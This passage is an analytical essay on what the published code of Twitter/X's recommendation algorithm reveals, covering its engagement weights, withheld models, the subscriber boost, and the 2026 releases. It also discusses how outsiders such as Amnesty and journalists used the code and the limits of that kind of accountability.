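*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports an early reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. According to Allen, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* gives a reply's weight under the 2023 system as 13.5. Narayanan noticed that Twitter had already edited the file once since the release, which may explain the difference. If so,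 Twitter halved the value of a reply soon after making it public.

Outsiders still could not run the system, because Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them, which Narayanan says it could not release without violating users' privacy. They therefore could not use the code to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. Twitter also left out most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking tweets, because it feared that people would use the code to evade detection. Narayanan considered this a serious gap, since platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

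The code confirmed that Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four. The subscription page advertised priority for subscribers' replies but did not mention a boost for their ordinary tweets. The NYU analysis suggested that evidence in the code might matter to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in a way that Elon Musk's announcement of the scheme had not. But Narayanan points out that the multiplier's effect on a tweet's reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, and that only Twitter could measure it.

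### A disclosure withdrawn and restored

In January 2026, X published a new version of its code without the weights, which it said it had excluded "for security reasons". It could leave them out because it had never been obliged to publish them. The new system also used a language model similar to X's chatbot Grok to predict what each user would engage with. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the release "redacted" and said it gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for oversight. He argued that more of the decisions were now happening inside neural networks that even X's engineers could not fully understand. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

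X released far more on 13 August 2026, including the weights. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the published code was 10 to 15 times larger than before. X had let outside specialists examine the code first, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that they trained and ran its scoring system independently. This answers much of Lazzaroni's complaint, although training a scoring system on other data doesn't reproduce any actual user's feed.

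Reports of what X withheld seem to conflict. ETV Bharat reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, claimed anyone can now run the systems that filter out posts that break X's rules. Business Standard says X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post might break those rules. Both could be true if X released some filters and not others. A user whose posts have stopped reaching people would want to know about the systems that remain private.

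X also began testing a page where users can check whether X has labeled their accounts or posts in ways that may limit their reach. The trial covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. The page gives some users information about their own case, which a published formula cannot do. But a user can learn that a post carries a label without learning why X applied it or getting the decision reversed.

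### How to read a published weight

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to help examine the code, lists the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting a post. Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by Business Insider, gives similar figures for replies and copied links. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. Many users missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X has since added a long comment to the code explaining the mistake.

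Suppose the model predicts that you have a 20 per cent chance of liking a stranger's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores

0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15.

A stranger's provocative political post, with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply, scores

0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.225,

and ranks higher. But if the model also predicts a 0.1 per cent chance that you will report it, the political post loses 0.234 and ends up below zero.

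The weights differ partly because some actions are rarer than others, not only because of what X values. JOPR reports that, according to the code, rare actions need large weights to noticeably affect the total. If someone likes one post in 20 and reports one in 10,000, likes contribute an average of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per post and reports contribute 234 × 0.0001 = 0.023, which is almost the same. To infer the platform's judgement from the weights, a critic therefore also needs to know how often people take each action, and the table of weights doesn't include those frequencies.

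The table of weights also shows only part of the objective. After adding up a post's score, the system adjusts it further. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author to as little as a quarter. It also moves some posts to keep advertisements away from unsuitable material. Separate rules decide whether it can show a post, and they are stricter for accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

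The published code may also differ from what X runs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the 2025 repository, notes that the code contains default settings, while X sets the actual values as the system runs and can give different values to different groups of users. The release also lacked some of the services the code relies on. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to invite third parties to confirm that it matches the running system, as the Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Publication alone cannot confirm that match. The researchers who received early access in August showed that X's scoring system works, but not that X uses it unaltered.

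### What outsiders did with the record

In 2024, false claims that a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker had carried out an attack in Britain spread widely on X. In the riots that followed, mobs targeted mosques, refugee shelters, and Asian, Black and Muslim communities. Amnesty International (2025) used the published code to argue that the design of X's recommender had played a part. It judged the company by the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses through the design of their products and should address any harm they cause.

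The code allowed Amnesty to criticise decisions by X instead of blaming social media in general. The code could not show how many rioters had seen a given post because of those decisions. Amnesty also could not make X reply, because the Guiding Principles are not binding law and Amnesty has no power to question the company.

In August 2026, criticism of X's algorithm did draw a reply. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) describes outside research finding that the algorithm favors posts designed to make people angry. X gave no formal response, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied on X that the finding was out of date. He wrote that the biggest cause had been the algorithm's prediction of replies, and that the company had known angry replies were spreading such posts. In July, he said, it had given the reply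 predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which had greatly reduced the problem. Engadget's reporter remarked that this did not match her own feed.

Because X had published its code five days earlier, readers could check part of his account. JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, making it 20. That is four times the usual weight, not 15 times. Bier may simply have meant that X added 15, but without the code nobody outside the company would have known there was anything to query. In the example above, if the holiday photo came from a friend who also follows you, its score would rise from 0.15 to

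0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30,

and it would rank above the political post even if you had no chance of reporting that post. So the change could plausibly do what Bier said it did, though whether it did so depends on millions of predictions that only X can see.

This is a real case of objective revision, and JOPR describes it as the only change the repository documents from beginning to end. There is less reason to think disclosure prompted the revision, because X made it in July, before it published the new weights and before Engadget reported the research. The weights in use at the time had been secret since January. According to Bier, X already knew about the problem and acted on that knowledge.

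Publishing the numbers may also help people game the ranking. After the January release, users circulated advice on going viral, such as starting conversations or sticking to one subject. Thickstun said they couldn't possibly draw those conclusions from what X had released, but the August weights give them a better basis for such advice. If enough people write posts designed to make others copy the link, a copied link will become weaker evidence that a post is worth sharing. Narayanan acknowledges the risk of gaming but doesn't think it justifies secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and adjust their systems to resist it.

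### Records and the power to ask

Supporters of written objectives can point to benefits in these cases. The correction to Bier's figure, Amnesty's criticism and public knowledge of the subscriber boost all depended on X having published something. Old records can stay useful too. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* appeared in September 2026 but studied posts ranked by the earlier algorithm, which it reconstructed from the 2023 release. If Twitter had published nothing, the researchers would have had to infer its objective from the posts.

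Sceptics can reply that X chose what to publish, when to withdraw it and whom to answer. It removed the weights in January and restored them in August. When outsiders criticised the results, a former executive replied informally and nobody could ask him a follow-up question. Amnesty and the researchers could damage X's reputation, which counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition of accountability, but they couldn't require X to explain.

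An investigator would also need a record of what the system did. Readers of the log from the Hugging Face break-in have part of that record, but they can't see the rewards behind the agent's reasoning. Readers of X's code can see what the company rewards, but rarely what it showed to whom. Neither group can trace a particular harm from the objective to the result without more evidence from the company.

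European regulators can demand such evidence, at least for some systems. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models, and a text on EUR-Lex sets out how it may open proceedings, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission could then ask a more specific question of a company that gives "helpfulness" as its objective. The public might still learn little because the technical file stays confidential, so people would have to rely on the regulator to ask for them.

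Legal powers do not guarantee answers either. Loomis went to court and still could not learn how the software had scored him. Brauneis and Goodman had a legal right to request records from American agencies, but most agencies had no record of what their software was for. A duty to document the objective would have helped the researchers more than a stronger right of access. Amnesty, by contrast, already had much of X's code and needed somebody with the authority to make the company respond.
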